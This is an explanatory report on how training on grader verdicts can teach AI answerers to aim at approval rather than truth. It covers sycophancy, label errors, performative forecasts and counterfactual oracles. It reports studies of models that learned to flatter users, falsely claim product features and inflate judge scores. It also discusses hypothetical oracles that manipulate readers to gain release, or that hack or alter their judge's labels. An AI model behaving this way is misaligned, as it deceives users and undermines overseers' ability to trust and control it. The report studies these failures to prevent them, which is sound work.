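# Training question-answering AI to aim at truth rather than approval

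## Truth, labels and recorded scores as targets of training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to answer questions in two stages. They first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train them further by rewarding answers that are judged correct. That judgment may come from a person, another AI model, a program that compares the answer with a stored one, or a later event that settles the question. Any of these can be wrong, so a model that has learned to give answers judged correct has not necessarily learned to give true ones. The difference matters most when people consult the model because they cannot check the answer themselves.

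The *answerer* is the AI system in training. The *grader* is the person, model or program whose verdict sets the reward. A *label* is the answer recorded as correct for a training question, whether or not it is true. *Approval* is a grader's favourable verdict on an answer, whether or not the answer is true. The *recorded score* is the number that the training process stores and uses as the reward. Here, an answerer "aims at" truth, labels, approval or the recorded score if its answers keep tracking that target when it differs from the others. The phrase implies nothing about conscious intentions.

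### How training changes an answerer

The simplest method is imitation. Developers collect questions with labels, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make each label a more probable response to its question.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. People are too slow to judge millions of answers, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices and use its output as the reward. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. A 60% probability of preferring A corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4.

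An automatic checker can replace the raters on tasks that allow it. For example, a program can compare the final number with an answer key or run tests on code. Where no key exists, developers often use another language model as a judge.

The reward changes the model in small steps. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics using a typical method. At each step, the model answered eight problems eight times each, and a grader scored every answer. The training program then subtracted the average score for that problem from each answer's score, rescaled the result, and adjusted the parameters slightly to make above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. For example, if three of the eight answers to a problem score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.375, and subtracting it leaves +0.625 for each accepted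 answer and −0.375 for each rejected one. Each run took 150 to 250 steps.

There is a formula for where such a process ends up in the ideal case, when training also penalises the model for straying from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it in this form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

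Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers that start equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0, end at 88% and 12% when $\beta$ is 2. Because the formula uses only the value of $r$, training gives the same boost to an answer that earned a 1 by being true and an answer that earned a 1 by fooling the grader.

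### Three targets

An "accurate" answerer could be aiming at the truth, at the label (the answer recorded as correct) or at the recorded score. Labels can be wrong, which is a well-known problem. *TruthRL* (2025), a method meant to make models more truthful, uses a model judge instructed to treat the label as always correct, so a true answer to a mislabeled question gets 0. The score can also differ from what the label implies. If the label is "New York City" and the matching program does not recognise "NYC", the answer "NYC" gets 0 even though it agrees with the label.

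*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) kept truth, labels and recorded scores separate in a programming task. A program was correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. Student programmers had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. The reward in training was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes the experiment's findings, but its objections don't affect the distinction between the three measures.

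How much the difference matters depends on the kind of error in the labels. Suppose labelers get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. An answerer that always gives the true answer scores 950 against these labels. If the 50 errors follow a pattern, for instance because they all concern one popular misconception, an answerer that has learned the pattern repeats the misconception on those questions and scores 1,000. Training favours it over the truthful answerer, and its advantage comes entirely from false answers.

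Now scatter the same 50 errors at random. Nothing in a question reveals whether the labeler slipped, so the likeliest label for any new question is still the true answer. An answerer that only wants to match labels can do no better than tell the truth, and it too expects 950. (It could memorise the errors on the training questions, but that gains it nothing on others.)

Real errors fall somewhere in between, and even a partial pattern can make copying the labelers' errors score higher than telling the truth. Suppose 60 of the questions are of a recognisable kind and contain 45 of the errors. Giving the labelers' usual wrong answer on all 60 matches 45 of those labels, instead of the 15 that true answers would match, and raises the total from 950 to 980. If labelers were wrong on fewer than half of the questions of that kind, true answers would still score higher. This report uses *systematic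 error* to mean a difference between label and truth that an answerer can learn to predict.

Experiments support this contrast. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions or to say "I don't know" for half a point. One grader's errors had no pattern. It accepted a wrong answer whenever a scrambling function of the question and answer landed in a fixed 35% of its range. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions, so the model had memorised which wrong answers were accepted. On new questions the grader accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance.

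A patterned error had a very different effect. Among 750 training questions, the answerer correctly named twelve capitals of former states, and a model judge set to be strict rejected eleven of them. On new questions, the trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. To check whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections at a more lenient setting and changed only the verdicts on the twelve capitals by hand. The model refused to name 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

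Human labelers also seem to make errors in patterns. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human label errors correlate with the text of the item, so a model can learn them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two feedback datasets leaned in one direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ordinary testing can miss these errors because the test labels often come from the same source as the training labels. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports that models appeared to do well even with a quarter of the labels wrong when the same errors were added to the training and validation data.

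Perfect labels would remove the 50-point advantage and still leave the target open. Suppose the labelers make no mistakes and the program stores every score correctly. One answerer reports what is true, another predicts what the labelers wrote, and another predicts which answer will produce a high number. All three give the same 1,000 answers and collect the same 1,000 points, and since the update depends only on the points, training has no way to prefer one to another. Which of them emerges depends on other things, such as what the model had learned beforehand and which rule is easiest to acquire. The difference shows only on later questions where the targets separate: one that the labelers would get wrong, say, or one where a false answer would please. (As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes, a model that serves its developer and a model that serves its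 grader typically behave alike.)

### Approval without correctness

The best-known systematic error in human ratings is a preference for agreement. Researchers call the resulting behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning that the model affirms a user's stated or implied view even when the facts contradict it. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues reported sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that human raters in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts both this episode and the earlier research.

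Later work suggests that raters are less to blame for models' tendency to agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three large sets of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and this preference was often strongest where the user was right and the answer should have agreed. On false moral and interpersonal claims, raters in one dataset favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters in another leaned slightly against it.

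Shapira and colleagues argue that training can turn a small bias in the ratings into a large bias in the model. As an illustration, suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. If all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers another, the formula above multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 5, agreement rises from 30% to about 76%.

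Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a setting where approval and correctness can differ. An assistant (Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, both small open models) advises a shopper on three products, and only the assistant sees the table of their features. The shopper asks about a feature, decides what to buy and rates the service straight after the conversation, before finding out whether the product fits. The training data consisted of 10,000 comparisons from this setting. In training, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and the rater, so the human approval was simulated.

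The true value of a conversation was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the shopper bought a product without the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training on the immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true value fell sharply. For Llama-2-7B, true value ended below zero, so shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing.

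Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then tested what the trained assistants told people in 1,200 shopping scenarios. Each scenario had three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the product table. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present in 11.8% of the cases where it was absent and 20.9% of those where the table had no entry. After training, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. Averaged over the three versions, the share of claims that matched the table fell from about 71% to 44%. The model's own probabilities, measured with multiple-choice questions, changed much less than its claims did. It could still mostly tell which products had the feature, but it no longer based its claims on that information.

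The results of one experiment with real raters are in dispute. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human approval by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two question-answering setups and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. Chandna and colleagues then examined the code and found that, in the question-answering task, it had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model never saw the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to be right, so it is unsurprising if it learns to be persuasive. When they reran the task with a newer model, full passages and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on feedback creates some incentive to mislead. Still, the original percentages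 are a poor guide to how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

Only work with model judges offers a clean control. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that kept it from reasoning at length. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. When the reward came from matching the correct answer instead, with the same algorithm and data, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly. The inflation therefore came from the source of the reward rather than the training method, at least for this judge and task.

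### Scoring probabilities

Many questions can't be answered with certainty when they are asked, so a developer may want the AI to give a probability. A *proper scoring rule* scores probabilities so that reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The standard example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

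If an answerer believes that an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7, its expected score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, its expected score is higher, and therefore worse, at $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$. In general, an answerer that believes $p$ and reports $q$ has an expected score of $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, and the second term is zero only when the report equals the belief.

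Under many natural-looking payment schemes, raters can earn more by misstating their confidence. Wen and colleagues paid their programming raters \$9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence, \$4 for a correct verdict at 75%, \$2 for an unsure 50%, \$2 for a wrong verdict at 75%, and \$1 for a wrong verdict at 100%. A rater who was 70% sure could expect \$6.60 from claiming certainty and \$3.40 from claiming 75%. The researchers chose this scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

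A proper scoring rule elicits a belief about whatever is recorded as the outcome. Suppose the record is a rater's verdict on a statement, and the answerer thinks the statement has a 95% chance of being true. Because the statement contradicts a common misconception, the answerer sees only a 20% chance that the rater will mark it true. Reporting 0.95 gives an expected Brier score of about 0.72, while reporting 0.2 gives 0.16, and lower scores are better. The rule works as designed, but the belief it elicits is the answerer's honest forecast of the rater's verdict.

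The condition that the report not affect the outcome matters just as much. If a rater is so suggestible that the chance of a "true" verdict equals the probability the answerer reports, the expected score for a report $q$ is $q(1-q)$. A report of 0.7 gets 0.21, but a report of 1 gets a perfect 0, whatever the facts are.

### Three questions for any scheme

Researchers have proposed many ways to make an answerer follow the truth, and it helps to ask the same three things of each.

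In the shopping experiment, the assistant's answer could influence its own score, because the rater judged the service by expectations that the assistant had just raised. When Liang and colleagues showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for the rating, true value rose along with satisfaction.

The record can differ predictably from the truth even when nobody can influence the grader. An answer key can contain a misconception that its compilers shared, and an automatic checker passes some wrong answers. These differences are most likely to appear on recognisable kinds of question where the grader tends to fail.

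A high reward cannot show whether the trained model follows the truth or the recorded score, for the same reason that perfect labels could not. The evidence has to come from cases where the two disagree and the investigator knows the truth independently, or from examining what the model still represents but doesn't say in its answers. Yue and Vance did the latter by blocking the words "I don't know" in the model that had stopped naming former capitals. The model then gave the right city for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

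## Counterfactual oracles, scored only when nobody reads the answer

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. It might be safer than a system that acts on its own, since it can affect the world only through what people do with its answers. That effect can still be large. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a gloomy economic forecast can make investors sell. Researchers call a forecast *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. Proper scoring rules assume that this doesn't happen. When it does, the honest forecast usually no longer has the best expected score.

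In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle as a way around the problem. A random draw hides a small share of the answers from everyone, and a program scores those answers against what later happens. The program does not score the answers that people read.

### Forecasts that influence their outcomes

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the readers' reaction with a function $f$. If the answerer announces the probability $p$ for an event, the event then has probability $f(p)$. The paper calls a forecast honest if it is still right after people have heard it, so that $f(p) = p$. Such a value is a *fixed point* of $f$, and the forecast is self-fulfilling.

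Suppose the event's chance is $0.42 + 0.3p$ once $p$ is public. The only honest forecast is 0.60, because $0.42 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.60$. But 0.60 does not get the best Brier score. The formula for the expected score has the same two parts as before, with $f(p)$ in place of a fixed belief:

$$f(p)\,(1 - f(p)) + (p - f(p))^2$$

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits a forecast's expected penalty into the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest when its chance is 50%, and the squared error of the forecast. When the forecast can influence the event, the answerer can reduce the uncertainty as well as the error by pushing the event's chance away from 50%.

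| Announced probability | Resulting chance | Uncertainty | Squared error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.6000 | 0.2400 | 0.0000 | 0.2400 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.2350 | 0.0028 | 0.2378 |
| 0.750 | 0.6450 | 0.2290 | 0.0110 | 0.2400 |

Announcing 0.675 gets the best score, though it is wrong by about five percentage points. Announcing 0.75 is wrong by more than ten points and scores the same as the honest forecast of 0.60. A small enough step up from 0.60 always improves the score, because the uncertainty falls in proportion to the step while the squared error grows with the square of the step.

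Changing the scoring rule doesn't help in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores higher. If $f$ is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

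Their bank-run example adds a further problem. A newspaper's AI announces the probability $p$ that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

This has three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of them would be an honest forecast, but they describe very different futures for the bank. The Brier score doesn't measure which future is better for people. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09 because they leave the same uncertainty. If the AI is free to be dishonest, it gets the best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and lowers the score to 0.054.

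Whether a trained model would learn to do this depends on the training method. Supervised learning treats the outcome as a fixed number and moves the forecast towards it. In the example with $0.42 + 0.3p$, if the answerer starts by announcing 0.50, the event happens 57% of the time. If it then announces 0.57, the rate rises to 59.1%, then 59.7%, and the forecast settles at the honest 0.60. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes instead makes announcements that scored well more likely, and 0.675 scores better on average than 0.60. The gain is only about 0.002 per question, so it would take tens of thousands of resolved questions to distinguish it from chance. The gain is much larger in the bank-run example.

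Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists other ways the same behaviour could arise. A model might search through possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select the models whose forecasts came true. Or a model trained only on past events might infer, once people start using it, that its answers now influence what happens.

### Repairing the score

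Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the best forecast close to an honest one when there are two outcomes and a limit on how strongly readers react. These rules are hard to use because the penalty for a given error grows exponentially with the probability of one of the outcomes. If readers react as strongly as in the example above, keeping the best forecast within 0.01 of an honest one means penalizing a mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 34 times as heavily as an equal mistake near 1/2. Keeping it within 0.001 raises the ratio to about two quadrillion. (Both distances are between pairs of probabilities, one for each outcome.) An AI trained this way might become very good at probabilities near 2/3 and stay poor near 1/2. The researchers also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially.

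With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an error arbitrarily close to zero. For weak reactions to the forecast, the possible error grows at least in proportion to the strength of the reaction. In simulations with five outcomes, 948 randomly generated linear reactions and an ordinary quadratic score, the best-scoring forecast was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the resulting ones.

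The remedies they favour change the training objective instead. The answerer optimises its forecast while treating the outcome's probability as given, and repeats this after each round of outcomes, like the supervised learner above. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point. Prediction markets in which each trader has little weight also reach one, at least approximately. None of these methods picks a fixed point because it scores better or because people would want it. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that starts at 50% and keeps correcting itself drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%.

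Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the readers might take. If the forecast affects the event only through that action, each of these conditional forecasts has one correct value. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose distancing during an epidemic whenever the announced chance of a large wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. No single probability can then be right, but the forecast "a wave without distancing, no wave with it" is right whatever the policy makers do.

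Conditional forecasts give the answerer a new way to cheat. Suppose a company will run whichever of two campaigns has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the answerer is honest, the company picks the better campaign and the expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If the answerer claims that the better campaign has only a 20% chance, the company picks the worse one, and a correct forecast of 25% for that campaign has an expected score of 0.19. The better campaign never runs, so nobody finds out that the 20% was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out such incentives in general.

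They suggest estimating the event's own uncertainty from repeated outcomes and subtracting it from the score, which leaves only the error. That requires at least two outcomes of the same kind under the same forecast. Hudson proposes having two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so steering the company towards a predictable campaign helps the rivals as much as the predictor that did it. The proof assumes all predictors know the true probabilities. In Hudson's experiments, in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way did not learn to steer.

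### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke use an ordinary scoring rule but score the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Their main worry was that an oracle might manipulate people into giving it more control. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent, tries to get as much reward as it can, and has at least one possible message that would persuade its users to release it.

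1. A user asks for a quantity $F$ that a program will be able to look up later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle writes down a number $o$.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer. Call this event $E$.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic judge stores $o$, waits, looks up $F$ in a source that the designers chose in advance, and pays the oracle a score $S(F, o)$.

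The whole reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where the indicator $I_E$ equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The score is a proper scoring rule for numbers, for instance $-(F - o)^2$, where higher is better.

To see which answer is best for the oracle, take the expected reward for a given answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F, o) \mid E, o]$$

The probability of an erasure does not depend on the answer, so it only scales the reward and cannot favour one answer over another. And given an erasure, $F$ does not depend on the answer either, since nobody has read it. With the squared-error score, what remains is

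$$\mathbb{E}[-(F - o)^2 \mid E] = -\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2$$

These are the same two parts as before, uncertainty and squared error. This time the oracle can't change the uncertainty, so the best it can do is make the error zero by answering $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer.

Under this reward, the oracle gains nothing by writing a message that persuades the user to release it. If the user reads the message, the reward is already fixed at zero, and if the draw erases it, nobody sees it.

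A counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so the answer may be wrong once someone does. For example, the earlier event has a chance of $0.42 + 0.3p$ when the forecast is $p$. If its chance is 50% with no forecast, the oracle reports 0.50. After the user reads this and others hear of it, the chance becomes 57%.

One erasure can cover several questions, and their scores are added up. The oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. For this, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a version of the score whose expected value for an honest report is higher when the chosen outcome is more likely. The oracle then does best by choosing the most likely outcome and reporting its probability correctly.

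### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody hears a forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, and so on down to 0. If people hear the forecast, investors and customers react, and each company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of its forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$ if the oracle announces 6.

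The self-fulfilling forecast for this company is 10.5, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. An oracle that learned from the forecasts people heard would move toward that number. If it announced 6, the profit would be 7.8. If it then announced 7.8, the profit would be 8.88, and so on. At 10.5 its forecast would be perfectly accurate, but the announcement would have raised the profit by three quarters.

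The counterfactual oracle in the experiment was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took the company's identity as input and output a profit forecast. It learned only from erased episodes, where its error fell to zero. In the other episodes, its error levelled off well above zero because it never learned how its forecasts changed profits. For example, if a company earns 6 when nobody sees a forecast, the trained network outputs 6, but the company then earns 7.8. By the formula, the forecast is too low by 30% of what the company would have earned unaided, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if users ask about all companies equally often.

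The experiment confirms the algebra and little else. The network had only 26 numbers to learn and no model of investors, so it could not have tried to manipulate anyone. The experiment does clearly show that users of such an oracle would get forecasts that need correcting. They could make the correction, in this case by adding 30%, only if they knew how people react to the forecasts.

### The same design as supervised learning

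Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translated the proposal into ordinary machine-learning terms. Erasing an answer means choosing that question as a training example. The label comes from the world, and until it is recorded, people may see the question but not the oracle's answer. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so that it can adapt when the world changes.

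On this reading, the main difference from training a model first and releasing it afterwards is that the random draw comes after the answer. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which Wei Dai quotes, explains why this matters. If the learner can't predict the draw, the training questions cannot differ noticeably from the questions people use it for, so an oracle that behaves well on the scored questions should behave well on the others too. Training on past events alone doesn't guarantee this, because questions about the past may differ from new ones in ways that a model can recognise. Christiano thought that most practical systems would not need such a strict version, and valued it mainly as evidence that a robust solution exists.

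The guarantee covers the answers but not their consequences. People act on the answers they read, and no training example contains the results of those actions.

### Oracles that care about later questions

The derivation assumes that the oracle tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode. If it also tried to maximize later rewards, it would again have an incentive to influence its readers, even though it earns nothing for answers they read. It might steer them towards questions whose answers are easy to predict, or towards giving it control over the judge. Shutting the system down after each answer doesn't rule this out, because a nearly identical copy will answer the next question, and the oracle might try to increase that copy's reward too.

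Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that optimises only for the current episode. A trained model might or might not do this, and commenters under Wei Dai's post debated whether it would. Wei Dai pointed out that each training step improves the score on a single question. A model that gave up accuracy now for better scores later would do worse on that question, and the step would shift it away from that behaviour. Christiano added that most learning algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within an episode. Evan Hubinger replied that models with longer-term aims might be simpler or easier for training to find, so training could produce them without ever rewarding those aims. Methods that keep whichever models score best over many episodes would reward longer-term aims directly.

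The timing of the draw gives some protection even against an oracle with longer-term aims, because the oracle has to write its answer before it knows whether anyone will read it. It therefore can't manipulate readers while giving the judge accurate answers. If manipulating people requires a wrong number, the judge will find the error when scoring the erased answers. But if the oracle can manipulate people without being less accurate, for instance through its choice of words, training does nothing to prevent it. A single number leaves much less room for this than a page of prose. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design in the same paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts answers further, to a short list that people consider safe.

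### How many answers the design costs

Only erased answers train the oracle. If the draw erases 1% of answers, getting 1,000 training examples takes 100,000 questions and leaves 1,000 users without an answer. At 10% it takes only 10,000 questions, but one user in ten gets no answer. The judge also can't score an answer until the outcome is known, so a prediction of a share price three months ahead takes three months to score. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes count these losses and delays, along with the lost chance to learn from the other episodes, as the main drawback of the training process.

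Rare erasures also make early training risky. If 1% of answers are erased, people read the other 99% while the oracle has barely begun to learn, and some of those answers could be harmful by accident. A random answer seems very unlikely to be both harmful and persuasive, but it could easily be bad advice. The obvious fix is to train the oracle on past events first and use erasures only to keep it up to date.

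Giving the oracle a reward of zero when people read its answer causes a subtler problem, because zero is also the reward for a perfect answer under the squared-error score. If the learner updates on every episode, a poor answer that someone read will earn more than a good answer that the judge scored slightly below zero. This does no harm on average, since every answer has the same chance of being read, but it adds a lot of noise when erasures are rare. The experiment with the companies avoided the problem by skipping the update whenever someone read the answer.

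*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a variant in which real users see every answer. The oracle learns a model of the world from everything it observes, then makes a second version of the model in which the users always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in that second version and shows it to the real users.

Holtman's variant shifts the difficulty to the learning system, which has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, although its records contain no blank screens. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies this evidence. Without them, the system might use earlier occasions when people received an answer to some other question, which told them nothing about the present one. That could work if the questions are unrelated. But if the system has a wrong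 idea of how people behave without an answer, only real erasures would produce the observations to correct it. In Holtman's variant, the oracle would optimise its answers for the wrong idea, and nothing in its ordinary experience would show the mistake.

### Several oracles

A user whose answer is erased will probably ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the oracle may anticipate it. If a user always turns to another oracle after an erasure, the original oracle scores best by predicting a world in which people have read the other oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would obey the rule, since users want answers to all their questions and can rephrase the ones whose answers were erased.

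The same thing happens without repeated questions if different companies run their own oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other's. Each therefore adjusts to the other, and the forecasts are stable only at the fixed points.

One of the fictional companies earns 6 when nobody hears a forecast. If it uses two oracles that learn from separate erasures, then when the draw erases one forecast, the other is almost always public, and the profit in that episode is 4.2 plus 60% of the other oracle's forecast. If both oracles start at 6, both soon learn to forecast 7.8, then about 8.9, and so on upward. With erasures at 1%, they settle at about 10.4, very close to the self-fulfilling 10.5 that a single oracle with no erasures would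 reach, even though neither was ever rewarded for an answer that someone read.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that the oracles must share the same random draw. If one draw erases all their forecasts together, the company earns 6 in the scored episodes and both oracles learn to forecast 6. Competing companies would have to agree to share a draw, and the agreement would have to cover every forecasting system that people pay attention to. This requirement seems to make the method nearly unusable for share prices, but it hardly matters for a question that only one user cares about.

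### Answers about a world that never heard them

Sometimes people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman points out that someone who asks an oracle about future dangers wants a prediction that will turn out false because people acted on it. If the oracle forecasts 10,000 infections and the city reacts, so that only 2,000 people fall ill, the forecast was useful. An oracle that selected self-fulfilling forecasts might instead have given a number that nobody would act on.

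For other questions, the user needs to know what will happen once the answer has been read. An investor, for example, wants to know what a share will be worth after the market has heard the forecast, and the counterfactual oracle leaves out that effect by design. Erasing an answer can also change events. If a government has come to depend on its oracle, losing an answer might make it postpone a decision, and the oracle would learn to forecast postponements.

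Rubi and Johannes consider asking instead about a world with no oracles. This would avoid the problems caused by repeated questions and rival systems, but nobody knows how to train for it, because no random draw can produce such a world. Many of the answers would also be of little use. Rubi and Johannes suggest that people in a world without AI systems might still produce useful AI safety research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI.

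The judge can score an answer only against a value that a program can look up, which excludes questions such as whether an argument is sound or why a war began. Even "will this treatment work?" qualifies only if doctors still test the treatment when the answer is erased before they see it. If they would have tried it only on the oracle's advice, the erased episodes contain no result to score. The remaining questions are mostly forecasts of measurable quantities, which people can check themselves if they wait.

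### The judge and its record

The oracle must not be able to influence the judge, which is the only thing that receives the erased answers. In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the judge is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, and that making it hard to hack would still leave an AI that is looking for ways to hack it. Wei Dai replied that a program that measures the distance between two stored numbers is a much smaller target than a human reader. That seems right for present systems and limits the risk, but the AI would still have a motive to hack the judge.

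Christiano answered that training would not favour such a hack, and that the real question is what the trained model is trying to do. Wei Dai then distinguished a model that minimises the actual distance between its answer and the label from one that minimises the number the judge computes. As with perfect labels, the two models get the same scores unless a hack occurs. Wei Dai noticed that even the first model is unsafe, because it could also reduce the distance by changing the label. The designers need a model that answers as though it had no influence on the label, even if it has some. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was unsure whether training could produce it.

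Erasing answers keeps the reader's reaction out of the score, but it doesn't correct systematic errors in the judge's record. Such errors can exist even when the judge is honest and nobody has tampered with it. The derivation treats $F$ as the quantity itself, but the judge scores answers against whatever its source reports. Suppose the companies in the experiment overstate their profits by 10% in the accounts that the judge looks up. A company that really earns 6 reports 6.6, and the oracle learns to answer 6.6. Erasing more answers would only make the oracle learn the false figure sooner.

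## Forecasters trained on events after they resolve

A counterfactual oracle learns slowly, because each training example requires hiding an answer and then waiting for the outcome. The outcomes of past events are already known and no forecast can change them, but the model must forecast them as if they still lay in the future. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on news archives in *Future-as-Label*. All four work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose platform generated the training questions.

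### From a news archive to a reward

For each question, the researchers chose a cutoff date and kept all later news away from the model.

1. From articles published before the cutoff, an automated pipeline wrote a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve afterwards.
2. A *resolver*, the process that decides how an event turned out, read articles from after the cutoff and recorded whether the event had happened. The resolver was Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model that the training left unchanged. The researchers discarded questions that it could not settle with high confidence.
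3. The answerer, the open model Qwen3-32B, read the question and the earlier articles, reasoned about them and stated a probability $p$. It did this four times for each question.
4. Each forecast received the log score, which is $\ln p$ if the event happened and $\ln(1-p)$ if it did not. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, but higher is better.
5. The training program compared each score with the average of the four and updated the model, as in Wang's runs on school mathematics.

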